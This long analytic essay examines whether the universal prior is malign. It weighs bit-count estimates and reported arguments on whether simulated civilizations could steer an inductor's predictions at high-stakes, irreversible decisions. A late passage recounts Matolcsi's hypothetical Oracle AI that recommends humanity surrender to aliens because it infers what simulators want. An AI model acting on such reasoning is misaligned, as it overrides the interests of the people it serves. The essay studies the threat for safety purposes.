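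Christiano did not identify any such bits in the exchange, and Kosoy did not prove that there are none. She suspected that different agents in the same universe must reach the same beliefs under her theory, but she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of the theorem. Her argument still shows that, if removing bridge rules closes the gap, the bits that specify location account for nearly all of the gap in the universal prior as it stands, and the estimates of $G$ and $G'$ matter far more than the estimates of anyone's physics.

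### Which machine does the counting

Every number so far depends on the reference machine. If the longer translator between two machines has $c$ bits, changing machines can move the gap between two hypotheses by up to $2c$ bits, because one hypothesis's program may grow by $c$ bits while the other's shrinks by $c$. Xu's examples show that this shift can be large, since the shortest and longest of his four Game of Life programs differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which is more than most other entries in the ledger.

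In principle, the choice of universal machine can decide the comparison between $S$ and $G$ either way. A built-in one-bit command for running Adversaria and reading its most conspicuous channel would reduce $S$ to almost nothing, and one for finding the inductor's camera would do the same to $G$. A machine with either command would still be universal. Giving the inductor's own physics a shorter description would not help the true hypothesis in the same way, because simulators who take the inductor's machine into account can use the shorter description too.

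The choice of machine has a limited effect on pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that it changes the guarantees for Solomonoff induction only by a constant. No such result is known for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior over environments. Leike and Hutter describe unlucky or adversarial choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically. Such an agent may consider it too risky to gather the data that would correct its prior. A constant of a few hundred bits can thus matter a great deal to an inductor that has to act, even if one that only observes would eventually recover from it.

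Xu considers turning this dependence into a defense. An inductor's designers might base the choice of reference machine on very precise details of their history. Simulators would then have a hard time working out which machine the inductor used, and no civilization would get the full anthropic update. On Xu's figures, the simulators would lose 20 to 30 bits. He points out that the defense assumes precise histories are hard to simulate and civilizations with different favored machines can't cooperate. It also wouldn't affect whatever the simulators save by ignoring stars and dust.

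### A sum with no measured terms

The published guesses do not even fix which side is ahead. Suppose that the inductor's universe contains a billion inductors that simulators care about, so that $G'$ is 30 bits, and take the other entries from the estimates above:

| Simulators' universe, channel and motive ($S$) | Camera's location ($G$) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (Xu's central figure) | 111 (Hutter's lists) | True hypothesis shorter by 47 bits |
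| 128 (Xu's central figure) | 820 (Planck coordinates) | Simulators' hypothesis shorter by 662 bits |
| 8,000 (Xu's upper figure) | 820 (Planck coordinates) | True hypothesis shorter by 7,210 bits |

A gap of 47 bits already means odds of over 100 trillion to one, so all three rows imply near certainty, but they differ on which side is favored. For simulators to have about a tenth of the weight, two sums of hundreds or thousands of bits would have to be within about 3 bits of each other. So anyone who is unsure of the entries should be unsure which side has nearly all the weight, rather than think that simulators probably have a moderate share.

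Counting bits is more useful for testing arguments than for producing odds. It shows that a trillion simulations do not add 40 bits to the simulators' side if one simulation in the right place would have worked as well, and that the size of the data alone favors neither side. A better estimate would mainly require knowing how short a program can be and still lead to a civilization, and how many bits it takes to define a decision maker on a stated reference machine.

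Neither count is likely to be settled soon. Hutter thought it would take a major effort to determine whether the Standard Model with gravity or string theory has the shorter program. Physicists have at least written down a good part of both theories, but nobody has written down the laws and starting conditions of a universe that provably gives rise to simulators.

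## What simulators would have to know and control

Estimates of description length assume that simulators who try to send an inductor its data will succeed. Several skeptics doubt this, arguing that beings inside a program know too little about how it prints its output, and control too little of their universe. The fullest statements of this doubt are Cohen's response to Christiano and a 2018 post by the forum user X4vier, *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*. X4vier had a strong gut feeling that Christiano was wrong but could not turn it into a formal argument.

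Simulators have to learn the laws of their universe, choose an output channel and gain control of it. They also have to find an inductor, understand what its bits mean, compute those bits accurately and pick the moment to deviate. If one civilization in $2^k$ gets through a step, that step adds $k$ bits to the simulators' hypothesis. But a difficulty supports the skeptic's case only if the true hypothesis does not share it, because bits added to both hypotheses cancel.

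### One cell in the Game of Life

A program of the kind described in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* might run the Game of Life from a small starting pattern, read one particular cell every 1,000 steps, and print a 1 if the cell is live and a 0 if it is dead. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Suppose the pattern eventually produces a civilization whose members are made of these cells.

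The civilization could control this cell with gliders, which are groups of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. To print a 1, it fires a glider from a distance, timed so that one of the glider's live cells covers the target when it is read, and it fires nothing to print a 0. Each glider then moves on and leaves the target dead again. As long as the area around the target stays clear, the civilization can print any string. At 1,000 steps per bit, a megabyte takes 8 billion steps.

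Besides solving these engineering problems, the civilization would need to know that this cell matters, that nothing printed before the first glider has spoiled the output, and which 8 million bits to send.

### Learning the laws and the starting point

A commenter on Xu's post thought simulators would have to realize they were in a simulation. Xu replied that they only have to realize their universe is computable. Christiano points out that nobody needs to run the simulators' program, since an inductor might only reason about what the universal prior contains. In his story, the simulators find that a Turing machine with 22 states describes their entire physics. They also know, from simulating other civilizations, that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. They cannot prove that they are inside such a machine, because other simple structures would produce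 the same physics, but they have reason to act on the possibility.

Learning the starting conditions may be harder than learning the laws. Xu's simulators prefer to control cells near the ones that were live at the start, because a program can point to those cells in few bits. X4vier doubts that the simulators could find those cells, because a state of the Game of Life determines the next state but generally not the previous one. For example, an empty grid and a grid with one live cell both lead to an empty grid. A pattern moving at the maximum possible speed may also have carried away some of the missing information, and the simulators could never catch up with it.

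Simulators could instead work forward. If the universe began with a pattern as small as the one in Xu's estimate, they could run every candidate pattern and compare the results with what they see. But each run would repeat the universe's history inside a small part of that universe, so they would need very good shortcuts. Otherwise, they could use a channel whose description does not mention the starting pattern.

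Only the simulators need to understand physics, since a camera records the same data whether or not anyone does. Christiano agreed that finding a simple model of physics might be hard in some universes. But if nine civilizations in ten fail to find one, the simulators' hypothesis becomes only 3.3 bits longer. He told X4vier that a skeptic would need many different obstacles of this size. Ten independent ones would add 33 bits, reducing the hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of ten billion.

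### Where the program reads its output

Cohen accepts that simple programs can contain universes with life, and he does not dispute Christiano's account of why their inhabitants would want influence. He first disagrees with Christiano's claim that it takes only a little extra complexity to specify how a program reads bits out of a universe and to signal this to the universe's inhabitants. Cohen replies that such a signal is nearly impossible.

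His reason is the design of the Turing machine he considers, which has an input tape, several work tapes and an output tape. The simulated universe is on the work tapes. The machine can write on the output tape but can never read it, so nothing on that tape affects the universe. The inhabitants could therefore learn everything about their world without finding any evidence of which events the machine prints.

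Cohen illustrates this with a machine that has ten internal states and reads two work tapes and an input tape, each containing 0s and 1s. Ten states and eight combinations of symbols make 80 situations. In each, the machine may print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing, which gives $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $10^{38}$. Even inhabitants who knew the rest of the machine's instructions would have no reason to favor any of these rules. For every machine that prints a 1 in a given situation, an equally short machine prints a 0. A random guess at the right rule would succeed with probability about $2^{-127}$, a penalty of about 127 bits.

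Cohen also thinks that an inhabitant trying to influence the prior should try special-looking places last. If the data came from a simple region of the universe, some much simpler program could print the same data without simulating the universe. The output more likely depends on the complicated parts of the world, which take a lot of resources to change. If he wanted to influence the prior himself, his best option would be to make the whole world develop the way he would like outsiders to expect theirs to. For instance, he might live in a way that shows virtue is rewarded, though he calls this "a big long shot".

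This last argument does not distinguish a place that is simple to describe from contents that are simple to describe. The target cell in the Game of Life has a short address, but once the gliders arrive, its successive states can encode a megabyte of camera data, so Cohen's point applies only to a place nobody has tampered with.

Christiano's main answer is that there is no single correct rule for reading out bits, because the same universe appears in infinitely many programs that differ only in that rule. The simulators want to increase the total weight of the programs that print their message, so they only need to control the channels with the shortest descriptions and don't have to guess which program they are "really" in. They could misjudge which descriptions are shortest, especially if they have the wrong reference machine in mind, but sending the message over many channels would reduce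 that risk.

He answers the point about 0s and 1s with an example. Suppose the inductor has seen a string $x$ and the simulators want it to expect a 1 next. They send $x$ followed by a 1 as high-energy photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that swaps the frequencies prints the opposite of $x$, which disagrees with the inductor's data from the first bit, so it has no weight. Any program that reads the photons and prints $x$ correctly will print a 1 next. The same ambiguity halves the share of programs that read a camera correctly, so it does not change the comparison between the two hypotheses.

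None of Cohen's $3^{80}$ rules would read a camera either. If physics were the Game of Life, a recording on a hard drive would be an irregular, moving pattern of cells that meant something only because of the drive's design, so a program would need many more instructions to read it. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of all ways to read bits from a universe pick out one particular camera, and that $2^{-600}$ pick out the highest-energy events in it. Simulators who can control those events would have a 400-bit advantage. They could also use star-sized clumps of matter, or the arrangement of matter as the universe disintegrates. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera such that Christiano could not find a simpler rule that a sophisticated civilization controls.

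Christiano notes that simulators act much later in history than the builders of the first cameras, and that more is happening around them. Both differences make a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read it" less likely to find the simulators' message, but he thinks the effects are small. As a rough test, he compares the fraction of the simulators' universe devoted to influencing the prior with the fraction of the inductor's universe devoted to cameras. If the first fraction is larger, and the effort also takes up a much larger part of the simulators' history, he expects their advantage to be overwhelming.

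Cohen conceded during the exchange that inhabitants are not completely ignorant, because they can expect the output to be simple relative to the world it comes from. Writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in that world therefore makes the string more likely to appear in the output. He still thought their control would be very imprecise, and he allowed 40 bits, later 25, for this step. His objection is that simulators don't know which of their actions would change the output in the way they want, not that their actions have no effect on it.

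His argument shows that simulators cannot discover how their program prints its output. But this ignorance adds bits to their hypothesis only if they misjudge which channels have short descriptions. They have an advantage here over the people who built the camera, who were not trying to make it easy for a program to find.

### Channels that start too early or lie too far away

X4vier suspects that in most simple universes, the inhabitants can't control the most natural output channel. The obvious way to read the Game of Life is to start with some special cell at step 0, but a civilization takes a very long time to evolve. By then the program has printed a huge number of bits that nobody chose, and they almost certainly don't match the inductor's data. Location can be just as much of a problem, because if the simplest place to read our own universe is a particular point in space, it is probably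 too far away for our signals to reach.

Christiano replied that the true hypothesis has the same problem, because a program that reads from the beginning of time does not reproduce a camera's data either. A rule for reading the camera has to specify a late starting time and an awkward place, and he found it hard to see how such a rule could be simpler than every rule simulators could exploit. X4vier agreed that both sides needed complicated channels but thought Christiano's argument required the simulators' channel to be much simpler. Christiano responded that simulators can use whichever channel is least awkward and can concentrate on important decisions without the program having to define importance. X4vier eventually accepted his answers.

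Simulators can also build cameras, and Christiano observes that a camera is a channel a civilization can control, so their best channel is no harder to describe than the best camera they could build. That channel could still be harder to describe than the inductor's camera, since the simulators' universe may be larger or older. But their limited reach alone can give the true hypothesis a large advantage only if cameras are much harder to locate in their universe than in the inductor's.

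Specifying a late starting time can take many bits, but a commenter in another forum thread found a way to avoid this. The program could watch one place and start printing only after a particular short sequence appeared there. The simulators would send the sequence when they were ready, so they would not need to know the age of their universe.

In the Game of Life, the sequence would have to be one that debris doesn't produce. A long run of 1s would be a poor choice, because a 2-by-2 block of live cells never changes. Suppose the program reads the cell $10^{18}$ times before the civilization takes control of it, and the results resemble coin tosses. A particular 80-bit sequence then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing before the civilization takes control. Writing the sequence into the program would take 80 bits, or fewer if it follows a simple pattern that debris would not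 produce. The true hypothesis can use the same kind of rule only if the camera's data happen to begin with something distinctive, whereas simulators can arrange for theirs to.

### Channels that move too fast

Even a channel that simulators can reach may be too fast for them to control. X4vier notes that the Game of Life can carry out any computation, but suspects that it can't always deliver the results to one cell at one bit per step. X4vier compares this to building the video game Minecraft inside Minecraft, which is possible, but the inner game can't run as fast as the outer one. If simulators had to compute each bit of the inductor's data as the channel output it, they would fall behind immediately.

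Xu points out that the simulators can finish the whole calculation before they broadcast anything, then store the result and send it at whatever speed the channel requires. Christiano gave X4vier a similar answer, though he was less sure that it works as well for a program that also receives input while it runs. In that case, the right bits might depend on information that has not yet arrived.

Advance calculation does not remove the physical limit on how fast simulators can control a cell. In the Game of Life, gliders on the same path have to be at least 14 steps apart, so a single stream of them can't set a cell to any desired value at every step. Some other device might, but perhaps none can. Xu grants that a universe's physics may rule out arbitrary control of some channels, but says simulators would then use the simplest channel they can control. Reading a cell every 1,000 steps instead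 of every step adds about ten bits to the program if the number has to be written out in full. A rule for reading a camera also has to specify when to take each reading, so the speed limit matters only if every channel slow enough to control has a much longer description than the camera.

### What the bits mean to an inductor

The commenter on Xu's post who thought simulators would have to realize they were in a simulation also objected that a string's meaning depends on how it is used. The same 64 bits might be part of a photograph or the output of a random number generator that someone is testing. Simulators who don't know how an inductor will interpret a string have no reason to make one string more likely than another. The commenter could not imagine why an alien would want to bias a random number generator.

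Xu replied that the simulators would model the decisions people make with the prior, and so would know how those people interpret the string. In Christiano's story, they do this by running large numbers of simulated histories and looking for important uses of Solomonoff induction. They learn how each inductor defines its prior and how it connects its sensors to its hypotheses. They then pick their target at random from the inductors they have studied.

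A long string also greatly narrows down who could be reading it. If the simulators print a megabyte of video from one laboratory's camera, their program keeps its weight only for inductors that have received the same megabyte. The laboratory's equipment then determines what the next bit means. Two inductors with the same data could still use it differently, but this becomes less likely as the data gets longer. The commenter is right about a 64-bit string, because many users could have the same string and few of them would be deciding anything important. But Xu's argument concerns decisions that control substantial resources.

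Only simulators need to work out what the camera's data are for, because the true hypothesis can print the data without interpreting them. But simulators who have a detailed simulation of the inductor's world can look this up. As nostalgebraist objects, they may still be unable to simulate what the inductor does with the data if it uses a prior that no program can compute. Apart from that, they can learn how the data are used if they have the resources to run a good enough simulation.

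### The price of accurate data

X4vier argues that although the universal prior ignores running time, simulators can't, because they have other uses for their computers. They would have to simulate many kinds of universes, work out which ones they cared about, find the inductors there and perhaps simulate their own universe to choose a channel. All this would give them only a small influence over someone else's beliefs, and they might prefer to use the resources to simulate happy copies of themselves.

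Xu regards how much computation this would take as an empirical question. The amount is largely the same however many universes simulators influence, and there are many others to influence, so they may judge the additional influence worth the computation. Christiano adds that simulators can calculate a data stream once and send it over any number of channels.

One exact run of a universe provides the data for every inductor in it, and one survey of possible civilizations can guide many later choices. But an inductor in a different universe, or with a different history, needs another exact run, so the computation per target is low only when many targets share the same simulated history.

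Christiano also argues that simulators can use fewer resources by deciding at random whether to act. Suppose that if they were certain to act, they would have 1,000 times as much weight as the true hypothesis and so control 99.9% of the prediction. If they flip a coin and act only on heads, they halve the resources they expect to use, and their weight falls to 500 times that of the true hypothesis, which still gives them 99.8% of the prediction. With a 1% chance of acting, they would expect to use a hundredth of the resources and still have 10 times the weight, or about 91% of the prediction.

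Cohen objected that if $100 is too much for a pair of shoes, a 1% chance of buying them, at an expected cost of $1, is no better a deal. Christiano answered that influence, unlike the chance of getting the shoes, does not fall in proportion to weight. He is right about simulators with a large lead, who would keep most of the weight even with a 1% chance of acting. But simulators who started at 2 to 1 would be left with only about 2% of the weight, so choosing at random whether to interfere would help them little.

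Accuracy is a more serious problem. An approximate simulation uses less computing power, but it loses weight for every bit that it predicts less well than the true hypothesis. If the shortfall averages a thousandth of a bit per bit of data, it adds up to 8,000 bits over a megabyte. That equals Xu's upper estimate for the length of a universe with simulators, and is 20 times the 400-bit advantage in Christiano's illustration. Simulators therefore need something close to an exact copy of the inductor's history, at least wherever the laws of physics make one event more likely than another. Truly random events don't matter, since the true hypothesis can't predict them either.

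Christiano considers this the hardest part of the simulators' task. He conceded to X4vier that exact historical simulations might predict much better than approximate ones and require a great deal of computation. In that case, he said, the universal prior might be benign once an inductor had conditioned it on real data. Xu also grants that the simulators would need more computation if the use of the prior in other universes depended on precise details of history.

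Simulators are at a disadvantage in computation. The program for the true hypothesis can run for any length of time without losing weight, so it can compute an exact history. The simulators' program can run just as long, but its inhabitants have to divide their computing resources between this calculation and everything else they want. Of the simulators' difficulties, only this one has no counterpart for the true hypothesis, which makes it the skeptic's best argument about what simulators could do.

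Nobody has estimated how many bits it is worth. Christiano thinks it probably doesn't matter, because simulators in very large universes could do the calculation even if most others could not. If only the largest 1% of universes, by weight, have enough computing power, leaving out the rest adds fewer than 7 bits. This assumes that the largest 1% are large enough and that some of their inhabitants care about what happens in much smaller universes. Christiano acknowledges that the issue is complicated.

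He also limited his concession to an inductor that actually computes the prior. An agent that only reasons about Solomonoff induction can't work out the exact history any better than the simulators can, so it can't use small historical errors to tell their simulation from the real history. Their approximation may therefore be good enough to influence it.

### Choosing when to deviate

Once simulators have an accurate copy of the inductor's data, deviating from it takes almost no effort. In the Game of Life, they hold back one glider or fire one extra. But they have to know which bit to change, and the change has to affect a decision the way they want. They can locate the decision in the data if their simulation runs that far. Otherwise, they have to predict when the decision will come, and they may reveal themselves by deviating at an unimportant moment.

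Cohen also argues that deviating "would be suicide" for inhabitants who believe that someone is running their program because its output has matched real data so far. A wrong bit might cause that person to stop the program. They would do better to carry on as usual, since whatever they have been doing has worked. He expects a movement to keep the simulation going to attract much more support than one that wanted to end it for an uncertain effect on another world. In his table of estimates, he allowed 5 bits for the decision to deviate, by which he meant that 31 out of 32 civilizations that tried to influence their output would do so in order to survive.

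In Christiano's scenario, the inductor may only be reasoning about the program, in which case there is no running simulation to shut down. He also thinks it much more likely that the simulators' output channel printed nothing before they took control of it than that the ordinary course of their history matched the inductor's data by luck. If the channel printed nothing, carrying on as usual would produce no useful output. Cohen's advice suits inhabitants whose channel has been active all along, but few of them would have matched a megabyte of camera data without trying.

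The inductor can also detect a deviation if it later observes what really happened. Simulators would therefore target decisions that the inductor can't correct afterward, because the damage is irreversible or no feedback ever arrives. A reply under Cohen's post argues that collecting more data would not protect the inductor if it must eventually make such a decision. The simulators could wait, which probably takes fewer resources than the inductor needs to collect data. If no single mistake could do much harm, the simulators would lose weight with every deviation, so the total damage would be limited.

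## Motives, rivalry and cancellation

Simulators who could copy an inductor's data and choose the right moment to deviate would still need a reason to do it. The work takes resources that they could use in their own universe, and they never see the result. Simulators in other programs may be working for the opposite outcome. Some skeptics infer that simulators would not try to influence the prior, and others that their efforts would cancel out.

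### Why simulators would care

A commenter on Xu's post had preferences about many things but not about other universes, and asked why simulators would be different. Xu asked whether the commenter wouldn't want to fill another universe with happy people, given the chance. The commenter saw the moral point but still thought the practical case was weak, because buying malaria nets is a well-understood way to help people on the other side of the world, while the universal prior is a very indirect way to affect a place one knows almost nothing about. Xu agreed that other universes were not high on his own list of priorities, but argued that beings who control most of their universe would eventually get to most of their priorities.

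If influencing other universes takes little enough effort, people could do it on a whim, without strong views about those universes. A commenter in nostalgebraist's thread imagined that our universe was deterministic, had a very short program, and had a center that a rocket could reach. People could leave a plaque there recommending the cartoon SpongeBob, and anyone elsewhere who computed our universe and looked at its center would read it. Simulators who need an exact copy of an inductor's data would have to do far more computation, so Xu's reply is weaker for them.

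Another commenter on Xu's post doubted that simulators could get anything they valued. The commenter argued that people mostly care about what distinguishes them from their neighbors, which a short program for a whole universe doesn't specify. At most, the simulators could cause some kind of life that might evolve in their universe to appear in ours. The commenter compared this to humans spending a billion years tricking God into re-creating slime molds. But a short program can produce a long message once its inhabitants control a channel. After the deviation, they can describe anything, including themselves, in as much detail as they like.

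Wyeth suspects that caring very much about the whole mathematical multiverse is a philosophical mistake. Even if it is, this protects an inductor only if nearly every civilization avoids the mistake. If one civilization in a million makes it, the simulators' hypothesis gets 20 bits longer, which is as much as Cohen allowed for motive. Those 20 bits would decide a close contest but would not overcome a lead of several hundred bits.

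In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano gives a subtler reason for doubt. The inductor in his scenario only reasons about the simulators' program and never runs it, so nothing the simulators do can causally change its conclusions. They have a reason to act only if its conclusions about them match what they actually do and they treat that match as a reason. Under causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the effects they cause, they would have no reason to act. The simulators' hypothesis loses weight if few civilizations treat such a match as a reason, and Christiano says the whole argument fails if none do.

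He thinks the argument is most robust when the inductor simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to influencing the prior. A civilization that might be inside one of these simulations has an ordinary causal reason to commit, because the inductor will detect the commitment and adjust its predictions. This version doesn't need the simulators to be as unusual, but it needs a more powerful inductor, one that can simulate at least part of a civilization's history.

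### Opposed aims

The cancellation argument, which Xu sets out before replying to it, supposes that many simulators do care. Simulators are unlikely to share preferences, so on average as many should push a given decision one way as the other. They can work this out, so they will expect to have almost no influence and won't try. If some try anyway, their efforts should still cancel.

Cancellation does not give either group of simulators a reason to stop trying to influence the prediction. Suppose the true hypothesis has 2% of the weight and gives the next bit an even chance of being a 1. Two groups of simulators have 49% each, and the first predicts a 1 while the second predicts a 0. The inductor then gives a 1 a probability of 50%, the same as it would without the simulators. But if the first group gives up, that probability falls to about 2%. Each group's effort therefore makes a large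 difference, given what the other is doing.

X4vier raised a milder form of the objection, saying that so many rivals would leave each civilization with only "a pretty measly influence". Christiano replied that this cannot make the prior benign. If few simulators were trying, his original argument implies that each newcomer would gain a great deal of influence, so more would join. They would stop joining only when the influence left to gain was no longer worth the effort, and by then simulators would have a large majority of the weight.

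In a simple model, each civilization that acts adds as much weight as the true hypothesis has, and complete control of a decision is worth 1,000 times the resources needed to act. Joining is worthwhile as long as a newcomer's share of the weight is at least a thousandth. Civilizations therefore keep joining until there are 999 of them, which leaves the true hypothesis with a thousandth of the weight. If complete control were worth only twice the resources needed, one civilization would join and the true hypothesis would keep half. Christiano's reply thus depends on influence being worth far more than the resources needed to gain it, and on there being enough civilizations willing to join.

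Rivalry weakens another of Christiano's arguments. He claimed that simulators can act with a probability of only 1% and still keep most of their influence, because they start with far more weight than the true hypothesis. In the exchange with Cohen, he concedes that this could fail if many others are trying to control the same sequence. Suppose two civilizations each have 1,000 times the weight of the true hypothesis. If one cuts its chance of acting to 1%, its weight falls to 10 times that of the true hypothesis and its share of the total falls from about half to about 1%, with almost all of the lost share going to the other civilization.

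### Whether one civilization outweighs the rest

Xu's first reply to the cancellation argument is that the rivals are unlikely to have equal weight. A civilization whose universe has a program 10 bits shorter than a rival's has about 1,000 times the rival's weight. For any particular reference machine, one simple universe might therefore have most of the influence, and its inhabitants would face no serious opposition.

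This depends on how many civilizations there are at each length. If $N(L)$ simulators' hypotheses have length $L$, their combined weight is

$$N(L)\,2^{-L}$$

If there is one civilization at every length from some minimum upward, the shortest has half of the total weight. If the number of civilizations grows by half with each extra bit, their combined weight at each length falls by a quarter per bit. About 50 civilizations, those at the eight shortest lengths, then have nine tenths of the total. If the number doubles with each bit, the combined weight is the same at every length, and no civilization dominates. The doubling can't continue forever, because the weights add up to at most 1, but it could last over a long range of lengths.

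Each extra cell that a program may set in its starting pattern takes one more bit and doubles the number of possible patterns, which can also double the number of rival civilizations. Xu allots 64 bits to the starting pattern of a Game of Life universe, enough for about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ patterns. If only one of them leads to intelligent life, its inhabitants have no rivals with programs of equal length, but if one in a million does, about 18 trillion civilizations have programs of the same length.

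The dominance reply is therefore plausible only if life is rare among the shortest programs, or if civilizations that share the same laws want much the same things. The first condition makes the simulators' hypothesis longer relative to the true hypothesis, because specifying a universe with life takes more bits. A defender of Christiano's argument can't assume both that civilizations are easy to find among short programs and that one of them dominates the others.

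Xu's second reply is that simulators with different values will care about different decisions. For a given decision, perhaps very few civilizations both have much weight and care about the result. This is more convincing for a decision such as whether a city builds a bridge, which might interest almost nobody outside the city, than for the decisions Xu is concerned with, which control substantial resources. Beings with almost any goal can use resources, so the decisions most worth influencing should attract the most rivals.

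Rivals might also appear within a single universe. The commenter who mentioned slime molds expected an intergalactic war over what to output. Xu thought war unlikely, partly because weights fall off exponentially and rivals could trade. Factions in one universe, unlike civilizations in separate programs, can also meet, negotiate and check whether the others keep their promises.

### A hundred equal rivals

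Xu also considers the case in which neither of these replies helps. If 100 universes have equal influence over a decision and their inhabitants all want different things, Xu suggests that each group act with a probability of 1%. The groups then have only a small chance of interfering with one another, and each can expect about a hundredth of the resources.

If the 100 choices are independent, the probability that nobody acts is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The probability that exactly one acts is $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{99}$, also about 37%. Two or more act in the remaining 26% of cases.

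| Civilizations that act | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | The true hypothesis makes the prediction |
| Exactly one | 37% | One civilization has no rival |
| Two or more | 26% | Rivals share the influence or cancel |

Each civilization therefore gets somewhat less than Xu's hundredth. It is the only one to act on a decision about 0.37% of the time. If rivals who act together share the influence equally and always outweigh the true hypothesis, its expected share rises to 0.63%. Acting with a probability of 1% still maximizes the chance that exactly one of the 100 civilizations acts. Simulators interfere with 63% of the inductor's decisions of this kind, and are unopposed in more than half of those cases.

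The random choice must give one result for the whole civilization. In a deterministic universe such as the Game of Life, a roll of the dice can come out only one way, so the program either acts or doesn't. But if a universe has random laws, the prior contains separate programs for the different results. Programs with a hundredth of each civilization's weight would then act on every decision, and the 100 rivals would compete in the same proportions as before. They could avoid this by basing the choice on something that is the same in every version of their history, such as a distant digit of pi selected by the inductor's data.

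Any of them could also gain by cheating. If 99 civilizations keep to the 1% rule and the hundredth always acts, the cheater has the decision to itself 37% of the time instead of 0.37%. Xu thinks they would not cheat, for the reasons behind functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of a procedure that other agents may also be following. An agent that decides to cheat must then expect everyone who follows the same procedure to cheat, which brings back the stalemate. This reasoning does not apply to a civilization that decides in some other way, and if even one civilization always cheated, none of the others would ever have the decision to itself.

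### Cancellation and bad predictions

Even perfect cancellation would not restore the accuracy of the inductor's predictions. Suppose the true hypothesis has 1% of the weight and correctly predicts that a dam will hold. The simulators' hypotheses have the other 99%, split evenly between predicting that the dam will hold and predicting that it will break. The inductor then assigns a 49.5% probability to a break. A city that relied on this prediction might evacuate unnecessarily, even though no simulator had succeeded in steering its decision.

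The damage is smaller if the inductor only has to rank its options, because cancellation that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts that drug A will work and drug B will not, while the simulators' weight is split evenly on whether each drug will work. The predicted chances of success are then 50.5% for A and 49.5% for B. The inductor is far too unsure of both predictions, but it still chooses the right drug.

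But the cancellation has to be very exact. If 51% of the simulators' weight favors B and 49% favors A, the predicted chances become about 50.5% for B and 49.5% for A, and the inductor chooses the wrong drug. The less weight the true hypothesis has, the smaller the imbalance that can outweigh it. A skeptic who relies on cancellation alone therefore needs a precise balance among simulators whose numbers and values nobody knows. This balance is unnecessary if the skeptic can show that the true hypothesis has most of the weight.

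### What a multiverse reveals about values

Some skeptics argue that nobody could know in which direction simulators would try to influence predictions. A commenter on Wyeth's post says Christiano's argument makes an invalid step in assuming otherwise. The commenter reasons that a multiverse containing every possible simulation contains simulators with every possible set of values, so learning that one is in a simulation reveals nothing about what the simulators want.

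Wyeth answers that if only one universe like Adversaria exists, Solomonoff induction will predict its inhabitants' values, though these may be hard to work out in practice. If there are several and they fail to coordinate, their values may still have regularities that make them "push in a common direction". Dai had made a similar point in the passage Wyeth quotes. People in Predictoria who expected many simulators to interfere would have good reason to study how the simulators' aims are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel out.

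The objection also assumes that because the universal prior contains every kind of simulator, it gives every kind equal weight. The prior gives some probability to every finite bit string, yet it makes definite predictions because those probabilities differ. If evolution in short programs produces more beings who want to expand than beings who want to be left alone, the prior will give more weight to the aims of the first group, even though it also contains the second.

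Matolcsi tells a story about an AI, the Oracle, that believes it is probably in a simulation. It has to predict whether humanity will be better off fighting a neighboring alien civilization or giving in to its demands. The humans would easily win the war. But the Oracle estimates that values like the aliens' are more common among civilizations in the multiverse than values like ours, so it infers that the simulators would reward surrender and recommends it. Matolcsi admits that the estimate about values is speculative, but expects that a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power could learn something about how common different values are.

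A commenter on his post objected that living in a simulation is equally good evidence for almost any set of values, because beings with almost any goal want computing power and might run simulations. In his best answer, Matolcsi argues that all simulators, whatever their values, want the inductor to hand power to an AI that would work out the distribution of simulators' values as well as it could and then serve them, because they would prefer this to having no influence. A second commenter replied that the simulators might instead be the humans, running the simulation after they had won and trying to undo the capture. Such humans would have the opposite interest in this one decision, though Matolcsi's argument would still hold if they had little weight.

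The dispute matters most for an AI that reasons about simulators without computing the prior exactly, because it must infer their wishes before it can act on them. An inductor that computed the prior exactly would not need to infer their wishes, because the simulators' outputs would already be in the sum. The inductor's predictions would shift in whichever direction had more weight.

### Bargains among simulators

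Simulators with different values could also agree on what to do with their influence. In Christiano's story, a civilization with a large advantage over the true hypothesis competes mainly with other simulators. He thinks they would be reasonably likely to bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources. Together they would then do only enough to give simulators as a group most of the weight. He told X4vier that he expected them to use their influence for a compromise among their values, but described this as a minority view.

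Civilizations in separate programs cannot exchange messages, so these bargains would be acausal trades, in which each side works out what the other would agree to and acts accordingly, expecting the other to do the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* discusses this kind of cooperation among agents across a multiverse. Ideally, all of them would follow a single compromise utility function that reflected how values were distributed among them. In practice, consulting a detailed model of this function for every decision would be too noisy and take too much effort, so the article recommends simpler rules. Christiano's simulators can spend billions of years on the problem, but they still have to estimate the values of civilizations they will never meet.

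Wyeth argues that Adversaria would need to coordinate and doubts that this is easy, because beings in computable universes have no access to the universal prior and may find it hard to reason about one another. Unequal power is another obstacle. A comment on *acausal normalcy*, a forum post about cooperation between agents that cannot interact, suggests that the more powerful a being is, the less interest it has in cooperating. A powerless being would gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, but one that knew it had no equal would probably see no reason to. Uncertainty about who is more powerful reduces the problem but may not remove it.

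A civilization with far more weight in the prior than its rivals has little reason to bargain, but it also faces little opposition, so its influence doesn't cancel. Civilizations with equal weight have the strongest reason to bargain, because otherwise they waste their efforts. Cancellation therefore requires rivals who are evenly matched and cannot reach an agreement. If they can reach one, their combined weight supports a single aim, and the prior is easier to steer than if they acted separately.

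The compromise might not be entirely bad for the inductor. Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct a utility function that would control the entire future. Simulators would care a lot about this decision, so the function would probably represent some simulated universe. But Xu says that if simulators trade, the function might include some fraction of human values. Humans would need something to offer in return, or other civilizations that shared their values would have to take part.

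### Deceivers who could be victims

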